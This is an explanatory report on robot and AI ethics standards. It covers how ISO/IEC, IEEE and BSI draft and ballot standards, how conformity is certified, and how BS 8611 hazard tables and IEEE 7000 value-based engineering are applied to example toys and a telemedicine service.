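# Robot and AI ethics standards: what they require, how they are audited and what they have achieved

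## What formal standards are and how conformity to them is shown

Robot and AI ethics standards are published documents that describe how to design, assess or manage robots and artificial intelligence to reduce harm to people and society. Engineers have used formal standards for more than a century to specify things such as screw threads. In recent decades, standards bodies have also written standards for how organisations run themselves, such as how they control quality or protect information. Ethics standards are more recent. BSI, the British standards body, published BS 8611 on the ethical design of robots in 2016. The engineers' association IEEE published the first documents in its 7000 series from 2020, and the international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should govern its AI, in December 2023.

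A standard is formal because of how it is made. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, a set of drafting rules, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). A company's own list of AI principles does not qualify, because nobody outside the company had to agree to it. Under the same rules, a standard is not binding by itself, but a statute or contract can make it binding by referring to it.

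### The bodies and who sits on them

Most countries have one national standards body, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States. These bodies are the members of two organisations in Geneva, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical and electronic technology). ISO dates from 1947 and has 169 member countries (Sankaran, 2025, *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*). Computing concerns both organisations, so they run a joint committee for it. One of its subcommittees, SC 42, has written their AI standards since 2017.

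CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members are the national bodies of the EU countries and some neighbours, including BSI, and their AI committee is Joint Technical Committee 21. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional society with individual members all over the world and no national delegations. An engineer, lawyer or philosopher can help write an IEEE standard by joining its working group.

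National bodies appoint the experts who write ISO and IEC standards. Under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), these experts act in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their country. ISO and IEC do not pay them. Their employers usually do, which favours firms and consultancies that can spare staff for years of meetings. Outside organisations can join the discussion as "liaisons" but cannot vote. In Europe, the consumer association ANEC has had this kind of role. Its experts contributed to the first standard for the EU's AI Act from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

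Standards bodies also adopt standards from other bodies, and the letters before a standard's number show where it came from and who adopted it. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is the guidance on AI risk that ISO and IEC published in 2023. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard (EN), and BSI then adopted it as a British one (BS). The Slovenian body SIST (2026) likewise published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European and national standard in May 2026.

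### From draft to ballot

An ISO/IEC project normally starts with a proposal, often from a national body. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote have to approve it, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, have to commit experts to the work. A working group then writes a draft. The committee circulates the draft for comment for at least eight weeks and has to respond to every comment.

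At this point the committee's chair usually judges, without a vote, whether there is consensus. The rules define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It does not require unanimity. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto.

Every national body, including those that have taken no part in the committee, then has twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. Under ISO/IEC rules, the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 21 participating countries approve the draft and nine reject it. That is 70 per cent in favour, which meets the first condition. If ten non-participating countries also vote and two of them reject the draft, 11 of the 40 votes are against,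 or 27.5 per cent, and the draft fails. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against without technical reasons.

A draft that passes with no technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee either puts a revised enquiry draft to another vote or sends out a final draft for a six-week vote under the same two thresholds. Nobody may change the technical content after the final vote. A project that has not reached this last stage within 36 months lapses unless it gets a single extension of up to a year.

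These thresholds matter more for ethics standards than for technical standards such as those for screws. A provision that a quarter of the voting countries find unacceptable can block the whole document, so committees will probably settle on procedures that people with different values can all follow, and leave the contested values to the user. IEEE similarly requires at least 75 per cent of the balloting group to return a ballot and at least 75 per cent of those voting yes or no to approve.

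In Europe, the later steps took about nine months for EN 18286, the standard on quality management for the AI Act. The committee's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went to members in October 2025. In Germany, DIN (2026) took public comments until 20 April 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the stage record for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published standard at the end of July. BSI can publish a purely British standard faster. It issued the draft *BS 8611* (2022) on 31 October 2022 and the finished text, which is the current version, less than five months later.

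### "Should" and "shall"

A single verb decides whether anyone can be held to a sentence in a standard. Take an invented provision for a companion robot:

"The robot should announce aloud that it is about to record a conversation."

This is a recommendation. A manufacturer who leaves out the announcement has passed over some advice, perhaps for a good reason (the user may be deaf, and a light may work better), and has broken nothing. Now change the verb:

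"The robot shall announce aloud that it is about to record a conversation."

This is a requirement, which ISO/IEC defines as a criterion "from which no deviation is permitted" if the manufacturer wants to claim conformity. The manufacturer with the light now has to add a voice or give up the claim. An auditor can check for the voice by starting a recording and listening.

The drafting rules reserve "may" for permissions and "must" for constraints from outside the standard, such as laws. Committees sometimes choose these verbs carelessly. KAN (2015), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warned that a badly chosen verb leaves users with unintended room for interpretation.

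Here, a guide is a standard that contains only recommendations. (ISO and IEC also publish "Guides" with a capital letter, which give advice on standardisation itself.) The cover does not reliably show whether a standard is a guide. ISO/IEC 23894 is published as an International Standard, but it gives guidance on managing AI risk (ISO/IEC, 2023). BS 8611 has "Guide" in its title, and BSI does not allow claims of compliance with it. Many other standards have requirements in the main clauses and recommendations around them.

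Under the ISO/IEC rules, a requirement must be objectively verifiable as well as worded with "shall". The rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective, and "The robot shall treat its user with respect" would fail for the same reason. A committee that wants robots to treat users with respect has to require something an auditor can observe, such as an announcement before the robot starts recording, or require developers to work through the question in a set way and document that they did.

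### What a standard can be about

That choice leads to four quite different things a standard can address. Consider a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine.

A product standard sets requirements for the finished robot. For example, it might require the robot to stop within a given distance when someone steps in front of it, which a tester can check with the robot and a tape measure.

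A standard for a design process, such as IEEE 7000, covers what developers do before the robot exists, for instance how they find out what future users value and how they use the answers in the design. Assessors check conformity mostly by reading records, and a team can follow every step and still build a poor robot.

A standard for a measurable property provides a scale for one quality of a system. IEEE 7001, for example, sets levels of transparency based on how easily people such as users and accident investigators can find out what a system did and why. Someone still has to decide which level is high enough for a given system, such as a medicine robot.

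The last object is the organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records through which the manufacturer governs all its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers these systems. ISO/IEC (2023) describes it as a way of managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the standard governs an organisation's processes, and that the definition of an unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or the law. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate but define unacceptable risk differently.

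Under the general drafting rules, committees should specify performance wherever possible, and usually leave out the manufacturing process in favour of tests on the final product. For a table, for example, they should specify how stable it has to be rather than require four wooden legs. The rules allow exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where the process itself has to be inspected. AI ethics standards rely on process much more than these rules would suggest, probably because there is no agreed test for whether a robot is ethical. That is reasonable, but it means that evidence of conformity is often about paperwork and conduct, and only indirectly about the effect on people.

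### Who checks, and who pays

ISO/IEC has its committees write requirements that allow three kinds of conformity assessment: first-party, by the maker or supplier; second-party, by the user or purchaser; and third-party, by an independent body.

In a self-declaration, the maker checks its own work and signs a statement that the work conforms to the standard. This is quick, and it is cheap because the maker pays no outside assessor. The statement's reliability depends mostly on the maker's reputation or its fear of legal trouble over a false one.

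In a customer audit, a buyer such as a hospital sends its own staff or a hired auditor to inspect the supplier. The buyer normally pays, unless the contract shifts the cost to the supplier. The buyer has good reason to look hard for faults, but the findings usually stay private, and a supplier could face a separate audit from each of its customers.

Independent certification replaces those audits with a single one. The organisation hires a certification body and receives a certificate if the auditors find that it meets the requirements within a stated scope. Dhiman reports that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. A weakness of this system is that the organisation chooses and pays the certification body, so one known for being strict may lose clients.

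Accreditation is the main safeguard against this. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, examines the certification body's competence and impartiality and can withdraw its accreditation. EU law provides for a single national accreditation body in each member state, which may not operate for profit. Even so, the certification body pays the accreditation body's fees, so at both levels the examined party pays the examiner. Not every certifier is accredited, so a buyer has to check who issued a certificate and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer for that standard.

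ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in July 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies use it to assess those certifiers. It appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so certifiers issued the earliest certificates under the general rules alone. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management certification as "a new certification market". BSI has a commercial interest in that market because it sells certification as well as writing standards, whereas ISO does not certify anyone.

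### The twelve standards

The table lists the current editions. BSI's *BS 8611* (2023), dated 27 March 2023, replaced the first edition of 2016, which is now withdrawn. ISO/IEC 42005, which ISO/IEC (2025) issued in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups or society. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), EN 18286 has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. Those who follow it are therefore presumed to conform with the AI Act duties it covers. The year in an IEEE standard's number is the year it was approved, which is sometimes the year before it was published.

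"In principle" in the last column means that the document contains requirements an independent body could check, whether or not a market in such certificates exists. Assigning the documents to objects is also a simplification, since several combine a process with a property. None of the twelve is a product standard in the ordinary sense.

| Standard | Year of current edition | Object addressed | Can a third party certify against it? |
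|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611, ethical design of robots | 2023 | Design process | No, it is a guide |
| IEEE 7000, ethical concerns in system design | 2021 | Design process | In principle |
| IEEE 7001, transparency of autonomous systems | 2021 | Measurable property | In principle |
| IEEE 7003, algorithmic bias | 2024 | Design process, aimed at one property | In principle |
| IEEE 7009, fail-safe design | 2024 | Measurable property | In principle |
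| IEEE 7010, impact on human well-being | 2020 | Measurable property | No, it is a recommended practice |
| IEEE 7014, emulated empathy | 2024 | Design process | In principle |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | 2023 | Management system | Yes, certification bodies do so |
| ISO/IEC 42005, AI system impact assessment | 2025 | Assessment process | No, it contains guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006, bodies that certify AI management systems | 2025 | Management and competence of the certifier | Accreditation bodies use it to assess certifiers |
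| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | 2023 | Risk management process | No, it contains guidance |
| EN 18286, quality management for the AI Act | 2026 | Management system | In principle |

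## Assessing a robot's ethical hazards with BS 8611

BS 8611 extends the risk assessment used by safety engineers to a wider set of harms. An engineer assessing a machine first looks for hazards, such as a blade or a hot surface, then judges how likely and how serious the injuries would be, and finally changes the machine or adds protection. An ethical risk assessment has the same three stages, but the harm may be to someone's privacy, dignity or peace of mind. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, compare ethical risk assessment to what research ethics committees already do.

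The 2016 edition defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage "psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given "the frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard". Suppose a companion robot tells its owner that it missed her. The hazard is deception. The harm might be her humiliation when she realises that the robot says this to everyone, and the risk depends on how often it says so and how much she relies on it.

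BS 8611's examples of ethical harm include stress, embarrassment, being disregarded, addiction and deception (quoted by Stahl, 2018, in *Pflegeroboter*, a book on care robots). The standard also lists addiction and deception as hazards, so it does not fully separate sources of harm from the harms themselves.

### The table of hazards

The main tool in the 2016 edition is a four-page table of hazards in four groups. Winfield and Winkle give the number as 20. Stahl names 19, and the two counts agree if intentional and unintentional deception are separate entries, as they are here:

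| Group | Hazards in the 2016 edition |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust; intentional deception; unintentional deception; robot addiction; anthropomorphisation; effects on employment; breaches of privacy and confidentiality; disrespect for cultural diversity and pluralism |
| Application | Misuse; unsuitable divergent use; dehumanisation of people in their relationship with robots; inappropriate "trust" of a human by a robot; self-learning systems that exceed their remit |
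| Commercial and financial | Appropriation of legal responsibility and authority; employment; equality of access; learning by robots with some behavioural autonomy; informed consent |
| Environmental | Environmental awareness in robots and appliances; environmental awareness in operations and applications |

The other columns give the ethical risk that follows from each hazard, a suggested mitigation (a measure to reduce the risk), a comment, and a way to verify or validate the result. MachineBuilding.net's *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) reproduces one complete row, on inappropriate trust of a human by a robot. The risk is "malign or inadequate human control", for instance when the robot obeys an order from someone with bad intentions. The suggested mitigation is a model of appropriate human control. The comment is that the robot should be able to reach a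 safe state with respect to its other tasks, and the last column lists software verification and expert guidance. The guidance is sensible, but the designer still has to work out what appropriate control means for their robot.

Verification is probably the hardest column to fill in. Clause 7 suggests six methods, including user validation, legal assessment and compliance tests. It also warns that verification needs a precise ethical specification, which may be difficult to obtain, and that validation results may vary between users. For example, the same joke may amuse one care-home resident and humiliate another.

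Clause 5 contains the broader guidelines behind the table. They draw partly on the *Principles of Robotics* from EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences. According to Stahl, the clause includes the norms that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, that humans and not robots are the responsible agents, and that robots should be secure and not deceptive. A designer could agree with all of these norms and still not know how to apply them. The table turns at least some of them into questions that a team can work through.

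### The comparison with a human operator

Once a team has identified a robot's ethical hazards, it has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A general principle in the 2016 edition is that a robot's ethical risk "should not be higher than the risk of a human operator" who does the same thing. Stahl describes this principle as a rule of thumb.

The principle works best where people already do the job and someone can count their failures. Suppose care-home staff mention a resident's medicine within earshot of others on five days in a hundred, and a reminder robot does so on two. The robot passes on this hazard because it causes less embarrassment than the staff do.

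Other hazards have no comparable human rate. A robot that seems fond of a resident gives a false impression every time, whereas a nurse who seems fond of her often is. The robot may also have to do more than the nurse to complete the same task. A nurse brings the tablets and leaves, but a robot that picks a good moment to speak may have to watch the resident all day. A fault in the robot's software affects every home that bought it, while one tactless nurse affects only one ward. And if the robot is better than the staff at privacy but worse at respect, the team needs a way to weigh one against the other. Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures even for single psychological hazards such as over-trusting.

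Designers therefore cannot use the principle as a pass mark for most of the 20 hazards. It is still a useful starting point, because it makes a team look at how people do the job now. Even where designers can apply it as a pass mark, meeting it is not enough. Clause 6 recommends a design in which ethical risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", so a robot that only matches a careless human falls short if a cheap change would reduce its ethical risks.

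### RoboTed, a toy on paper

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories, sings and crawls. It has cameras for eyes and sends speech to a chatbot in the cloud. Parents can also use it as a child minder, listening, watching and speaking through it from elsewhere. The assessment covers 13 hazards, which Winfield and Winkle sort under their own headings (physical, psychological, privacy and security, environmental) instead of the standard's four groups.

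| Hazard | Level | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Tripping over the toy | Medium | An audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheating | Medium | Consumer rechargeable batteries, not lithium-ion |
| Addiction | Medium | A function in which RoboTed "needs to sleep" |
| Deception of the child | Medium | No phrases that suggest feelings, such as "I like you" |
| Over-trusting by the child | High | A notification in child-minder mode, and the parents' own voice |
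| Over-trusting by parents | High | Removal of the child-minder function |
| The uncanny valley (fear of a nearly lifelike figure) | Low | A cartoon voice and early trials with children |
| Weak security | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Privacy | Medium | Immediate deletion of personal data after use |
| Lack of transparency | High | A secure data logger inside the toy |
| Unsustainable materials | Medium | Materials from sustainable sources |
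| Unrepairability | Medium | Replaceable parts, especially the battery |
| Unrecyclability | Medium | Parts that are easy to recycle |

Both kinds of over-trusting come from the child-minder function. A child may tell the bear a secret without knowing that her parents are listening. She may also tell it something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to say to their faces, when nobody is there. Parents may come to rely on the bear to look after her. Winfield and Winkle consider this last risk and its consequences so serious that they would remove the function. Removing it would deal with two of the four high risks, because it would also end the child's confusion about who is listening.

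Some of the other measures conflict with each other. The data logger would let investigators learn how a child came to be harmed, but its data might also amount to a recording of a child at home, which the privacy measures are meant to prevent. Winfield and Winkle limit the problem by keeping the data in the toy and storing only the most recent few hours.

The example is less complete than the standard's own table. Its risk levels reflect only likelihood, although the definition of ethical risk also includes severity. It has no verification column either, which matters because only a trial would show whether a suggestion such as the sleep function would shorten a child's play or just upset her.

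Winfield and Winkle list five hazards that were missing from BS 8611: the uncanny valley, weak security, lack of transparency, unrepairability and unrecyclability. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and four others, had already proposed adding all five, so the teddy bear mainly illustrates gaps they had already identified. Security was only partly missing, because Clause 5 already recommends that robots be secure, but the table had no entry for it with a risk and a mitigation.

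### Purrble, a toy on sale

*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) went on from an invented toy, which can have every risky feature its inventors want to examine, to a commercial one called Purrble. Purrble is a plush animal from Sproutel that is supposed to help children calm down. It starts out "anxious", vibrating fast like a heartbeat, and the beat slows as the child strokes it until the toy purrs. A simple counter controls this, gaining a point for a touch on the back and losing 20 when someone turns the toy upside down. Purrble has no network connection and collects no data.

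The assessment excluded ordinary toy hazards, such as eyes that fall off and choke a child, because Sproutel said it held product safety certificates. Of the 12 remaining hazards, seven were psychological and none concerned privacy or security. Purrble is meant to reduce anxiety, but a child might become so dependent on it that she panics when the batteries run out. The toy might also become known as a sign of mental health problems and attract bullies. One physical hazard was that the fur was not washable, which matters if a whole class shares one toy.

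A designer can trace most of RoboTed's psychological hazards to a particular feature and change that feature. Several of Purrble's hazards arise indirectly, through the people around the child. For example, a classmate may bully the toy's owner, which no feature of the toy causes. Winfield and colleagues gave one such hazard, the disturbance of family relationships, a level of "L/M/H", which covers the whole scale and in effect leaves the hazard unrated. They explain that the risk varies with the family and that a proper analysis was beyond the scope of the study.

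They also write that such risks are "not easily identified solely from the use of BS8611", and that co-authors with backgrounds in fields such as psychology, ethics and human-centred computing identified them. Two of the eleven authors had published the research behind Purrble. Few toy companies could assemble such a team, and one or two engineers working from the standard would probably find fewer risks.

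Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of their mitigations is also an open question. Thicker fur over the battery pack is probably cheap, but several of the mitigations involve limiting the time a child spends with the toy, which a toy company has little reason to want. Winfield and colleagues do not report that Sproutel changed anything as a result of the assessment.

### Finding hazards that are not on the list

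If the result depends so much on who takes part, a team needs a way to search for hazards as well as a list of known ones. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) argue in *X-HAZOP* that BS 8611:2023 and IEEE 7014, the standard on emulated empathy, list ethical hazards without describing a process for identifying them, and that development teams often resort to "best guess" methods.

The objection is a little harsh on BS 8611. According to Stahl, the 2016 edition advises designers to review hazards with the people and animals that the robot may affect. It also names scenarios to consider, such as unauthorised use, foreseeable misuse and the psychological effects of a control system failure. This is useful advice about whom to ask and what to ask about, but the objection seems right in substance because the advice isn't a procedure that two teams could follow in the same way.

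In 2024, Menon and colleagues presented their alternative, EHAZOP, as a proof of concept. It is an ethical version of HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), an established safety method in which a group applies fixed guide words to each part of a system. EHAZOP has eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply them to the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, and turn each combination into a "what if?" question about what the user expects.

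For example, if a robot reminds its user to take her medicine at a set time, "early" might lead the group to ask what happens if the reminder comes before she expects it, while she has visitors, and "never" what happens if it does not come and she has stopped keeping track herself. Not every combination makes sense, and Menon and colleagues intend the questions only as starting points for discussion.

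They ran two workshops. In the first, five university researchers, with backgrounds from architecture to robotics, assessed a humanoid robot called ARI at the University of Hertfordshire. In the second, 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 assessed a smaller humanoid, Pepper, at a girls' school in Hatfield. Both groups received descriptions of the same three functions: the medicine reminder, an offer to set up a video call when the robot detects that the user is lonely, and a prompt to stretch after a period without movement. Neither group had time to work through all three.

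The workshops produced 16 entries, three of which describe hazards that are not in BS 8611:

- Erosion of confidence: a user who hears repeatedly that she seems lonely begins to doubt her own feelings.
- Cultural flattening: a user comes to believe that the robot's prompts reflect a culture she ought to join, and loses touch with her own.
- Lack of associative control: a user's associations with company change, because the robot always presents it as a remedy for something bad.

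An engineer with a checklist might well miss these subtle hazards. The pupils were also quicker than the researchers to notice that the robot might not respect cultural differences, such as how much people value stillness and silence. Menon and colleagues attribute this partly to the different make-up of the two groups.

Of the pupils who answered the question, 75 per cent thought that they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. This is weak evidence for the method, because it records only what participants believed and there was no comparison group working without the guide words or with only the BS 8611 table. The hazards they thought they would have missed were dehumanisation, lack of privacy and cultural flattening, and they could have found the first two by reading the table. Menon and colleagues say that the groups were too small for statistically significant results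 and that there was time for only some of the guide words and functions.

A companion technique, CHAZOP, helps a group write and improve plain descriptions of a robot or stories about it, because people without a technical background can hardly assess a robot from its specification. Its guide words apply to parts of a text, such as plot, character and point of view. Menon and colleagues tried it in two workshops in Belfast, each with five writers, who brought their own fiction. The participants found it helpful, especially for inexperienced writers, but the workshops did not show that it helps anyone understand a robot. In the full process, the texts from CHAZOP are the starting material for EHAZOP. A workshop that combines the two is planned but has not yet been held.

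EHAZOP also covers only the first stage of a risk assessment. A team that uses it still has to rate the hazards and decide what to do about them, which involves the same measurement difficulties that Winfield and Winkle describe.

### The 2023 edition and claims of compliance

BSI revised the standard because new types of robot had appeared since 2016, with new ethical issues, according to its project page for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*. The changes are mainly in Table 1 (presumably the table of hazards), Clause 5 and Clause 7, and are meant to help users identify ethical risks better (BSI, 2023). The scope now refers to the robot's whole lifecycle. BSI warns on the project page that the proposed mitigations may not be sufficient in every scenario.

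BSI's summaries do not name the hazards added in 2023, but they probably include "loss of human autonomy" and "loss of human control". Stahl does not name either among the 2016 hazards. Menon and colleagues matched their findings to the 2023 edition where possible and did not mark either hazard as new, which suggests that both are in that edition. Standards New Zealand's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) offers a 74-page version with tracked changes that shows the exact differences.

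Even after the 2023 revision, a company cannot claim compliance with the guide. MachineBuilding.net reports that the foreword to the 2016 edition rules out such claims. For the 2023 edition, the same conclusion follows from BSI's general rules. BSI's *What are the seven different types of British Standards* describes the recommendations in a guide as "not specific enough to support a claim of compliance". BSI's *Style guide for British Standards of UK origin* (2022), which took effect four months before the new edition came out, also prescribes a foreword for guides that warns against quoting them as a specification or code of practice, though the warning does not mention compliance claims.

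BSI could have chosen an intermediate option by publishing a code of practice on robot ethics. Under BSI's *Rules for the structure and drafting of UK standards* (2022), users can claim compliance with a code of practice if they meet its recommendations or justify any deviations, whereas a recommendation in a guide only "conveys advice". However, a code of practice would have needed recommendations precise enough to check, and BSI might have hesitated because of the trouble with verification in clause 7.

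Safety standards for robots are firmer than BS 8611. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It does not cover toys or medical robots. The hazards it lists include battery charging, the robot's motion and incorrect autonomous decisions, but *Robot Accident Investigation* notes that none are ethical. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) describes a separate technical report from 2020 that sets out test methods for the standard. The maker of a robot that carries people can therefore test it, fix what fails and claim conformity. If a buyer asks whether the robot deceives its passengers or makes them dependent, BS 8611 gives the maker no such claim to offer. The best evidence would be the ethical risk assessment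 itself, which the buyer would have to read and judge.

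## Turning people's values into system requirements with IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000 gives developers a process for finding out what people value and designing a system accordingly. Unlike BS 8611, it contains requirements, so a company can claim to conform to it. The standard applies to products and services of all kinds, including AI, and to organisations of any size.

Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, helped start the project in 2016, served as vice-chair of the working group and wrote the first draft. *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), her short history of the project in Technology and Society, reports that 154 experts took part at some point and that the text won 93 per cent approval in a ballot of 77. IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. Spiekermann calls the underlying method value-based engineering. She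 and two of her doctoral students, Till Winkler and Kathrin Bednar, wrote most of the evaluations discussed below.

In November 2022 ISO and IEC adopted the standard as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, using a fast-track procedure for documents that a partner organisation has already finished. The adopted edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), reproduces the IEEE text with a new cover and foreword and adds no requirements. SC 7, the committee for software and systems engineering, was responsible for the adoption, rather than the AI committee, SC 42. This puts the standard alongside documents that systems engineers already use, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 on a system's life cycle, from which the working group took its initial guidance on processes.

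### The five processes

The standard lists the purpose, outcomes, inputs and outputs of five processes. The table summarizes them from two accounts by working-group members: *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) and *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering* (Winkler, 2023). A "value lead" is a new kind of employee who knows enough about ethics and engineering to guide a team through the work.

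| Process | Who takes part | Record | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and context exploration | Managers and engineers | Description of the system, its partner systems, data flows and contexts of use; list of stakeholders | The team has described each likely context in enough detail to analyse it |
| Value elicitation and prioritisation | Stakeholder representatives, value lead, project team, executives | Ranked groups of values, with the names of those who endorsed the ranking | Executives have endorsed a ranking that the representatives broadly support |
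| Ethical requirements definition | Value lead, engineers, managers | Numbered ethical value requirements and the system requirements that follow from them | Each value has requirements, and each system requirement has a measure of quality |
| Ethical risk-based design | Engineers, with managers for organisational measures | Threats, chosen controls and remaining risk | Each realistic threat has a control that the responsible engineers have endorsed |
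| Transparency management | The whole project team | The value register, plus a public statement of priorities | It runs alongside the other four and continues after launch |

### Describing the system and its surroundings

A concept of operations is a rough description of what a system will do, for whom, and with the help of which other systems. The fullest published example comes from a telemedicine start-up that Spiekermann and Winkler studied while the standard was still in draft. Patients would talk to a general practitioner by video, get a first diagnosis and, if necessary, a referral to a specialist whom other doctors had rated highly.

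The start-up planned to buy its video software from another company and store health data with a cloud provider. If hackers broke into the cloud provider, patients would blame the start-up, even if its own software was secure. The team therefore has to include such partners in the analysis and work out how much control it has over each.

It also has to list the people the system may affect, including those who will never use it. The start-up listed 20 groups, including students who might want a sick note on exam day and young doctors without enough of a reputation to earn a good rating. The representatives should include critics of the project, for example from campaign groups.

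Some technologies have no obvious context at this stage. The same computer vision software could be used in cancer screening or military drones. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend starting the analysis as early as possible, and no later than when someone trains or applies the system for a known industry.

### Three questions about values

Representatives and the project team then answer three questions, each based on a theory of ethics. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, give them in roughly this form:

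- Utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their consequences: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if many people used it?
- Virtue ethics, which is about good character: how would long-term use change the character of the people affected?
- Duty ethics, which is about principles that everyone should follow: which of the values at stake does the project team consider so important that society should preserve them?

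If the culture where the system will operate has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition. This partly answers the complaint that all three theories come from Western philosophy.

The start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Using the three questions, participants identified 214 possible negative effects on values and 253 positive ones. They had the most ideas in response to the utilitarian question and the most original ideas in response to the virtue question. For example, participants worried that doctors who rate each other would become competitive and dishonest, and that patients would lie to get a quick sick note.

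These totals include many repetitions. In 2022, Spiekermann and Winkler reported that innovation management students had identified only 54 distinct harms and 63 distinct benefits for a Viennese telemedicine start-up, probably the same one. That is still far more than 12, but the business plan was written to attract investors, and nobody had asked its writers to look for harms.

### Harm as damage to a value

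In this approach a harm is anything about the system that undermines a value. A team using BS 8611 finds "breaches of privacy" in the table and looks for ways they might happen, while a team using IEEE 7000 asks what privacy means to these particular patients and what would damage it. The team can also find benefits, since a shy patient may prefer to discuss a delicate problem from home, and harms that are unlikely to appear in a general list, such as the loss of respect between doctors.

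The working group chose not to start from a list of values. Spiekermann and Winkler defend this choice with a classroom comparison in which students analysed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the most important issue. The other group had not read the list but visited the shop and talked to customers. They concluded that helpfulness was the most important value, because customers wanted staff to come quickly. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that lists bias people's answers, but only the second group visited the shop, and that alone might explain the result.

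A list can also remind a team of a harm that nobody has thought of. IEEE 7000 includes an annex of typical ethical values, for information only. A sensible compromise would be to ask the open questions first and then check the answers against that annex or the table in BS 8611.

### Sorting and ranking the answers

The value lead sorts the answers using a scheme adapted from the German philosopher Max Scheler. A core value, such as security, is something people want for its own sake. A value quality, such as confidentiality, is a way the core value appears in a particular setting (the standard calls it a "value demonstrator"). A value disposition, such as encryption, is a system feature that makes the quality possible. Engineers can build only the dispositions, and whether people then experience the system as secure depends partly on the people themselves.

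In the telemedicine case, this sorting took several days and produced 14 core values. Patients' control over their data, data security and anonymity became qualities of privacy. Participants rarely think of everything, so the value lead then adds qualities from the law and the academic literature. For privacy, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds several, such as data portability.

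Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote from the standard. Stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, and the organisation should not use people merely as a means to an end. Leaders should be able to take personal responsibility for the ranking and commit to it in the business mission. The organisation should also follow any ethical principles it has published, preserve the environment as far as possible and consider existing ethical guidelines.

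The ranking can determine what a company builds. The researchers advised the start-up's chief executive to put sharing medical knowledge first and turn the service into a platform where doctors help each other with difficult cases. Such a platform would store and share a lot of patient data, so privacy would be among its top five values. The chief executive put equality first instead, which meant a simple help desk that would refer anyone to a good specialist, whatever their income or insurance. The help desk would store as little data as possible, which would also reduce the cost of protecting privacy.

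### From privacy to an acceptance test

An ethical value requirement states what the organisation or the technology must do to support a value. It is more specific than "respect privacy" but does not yet describe a feature. Some requirements involve no software. The fashion shop, for instance, would need enough staff to answer customers who press a help button.

For each technical requirement, engineers identify threats, which are things that might prevent the system from meeting it. They specify a control for each threat, and the control becomes a system requirement. The table shows one chain for the telemedicine service. The first three rows come from Spiekermann and Winkler, who did not publish a numerical test for it. The last three are invented to show how the chain could continue.

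| Link in the chain | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Patients' privacy | Published |
| Value quality | Informed consent | Published |
| Ethical value requirement | Patients should not consent to something they do not understand | Published |
| Threat | Patients tap "agree" without understanding a long legal text | Illustration |
| System requirement | The app shall state in plain language who will receive the patient's health data and why, and shall send no data until the patient agrees | Illustration |
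| Acceptance test | Sixty adults who are new to the service read the consent screen, and at least 54 can then say who will receive their data and why | Illustration |

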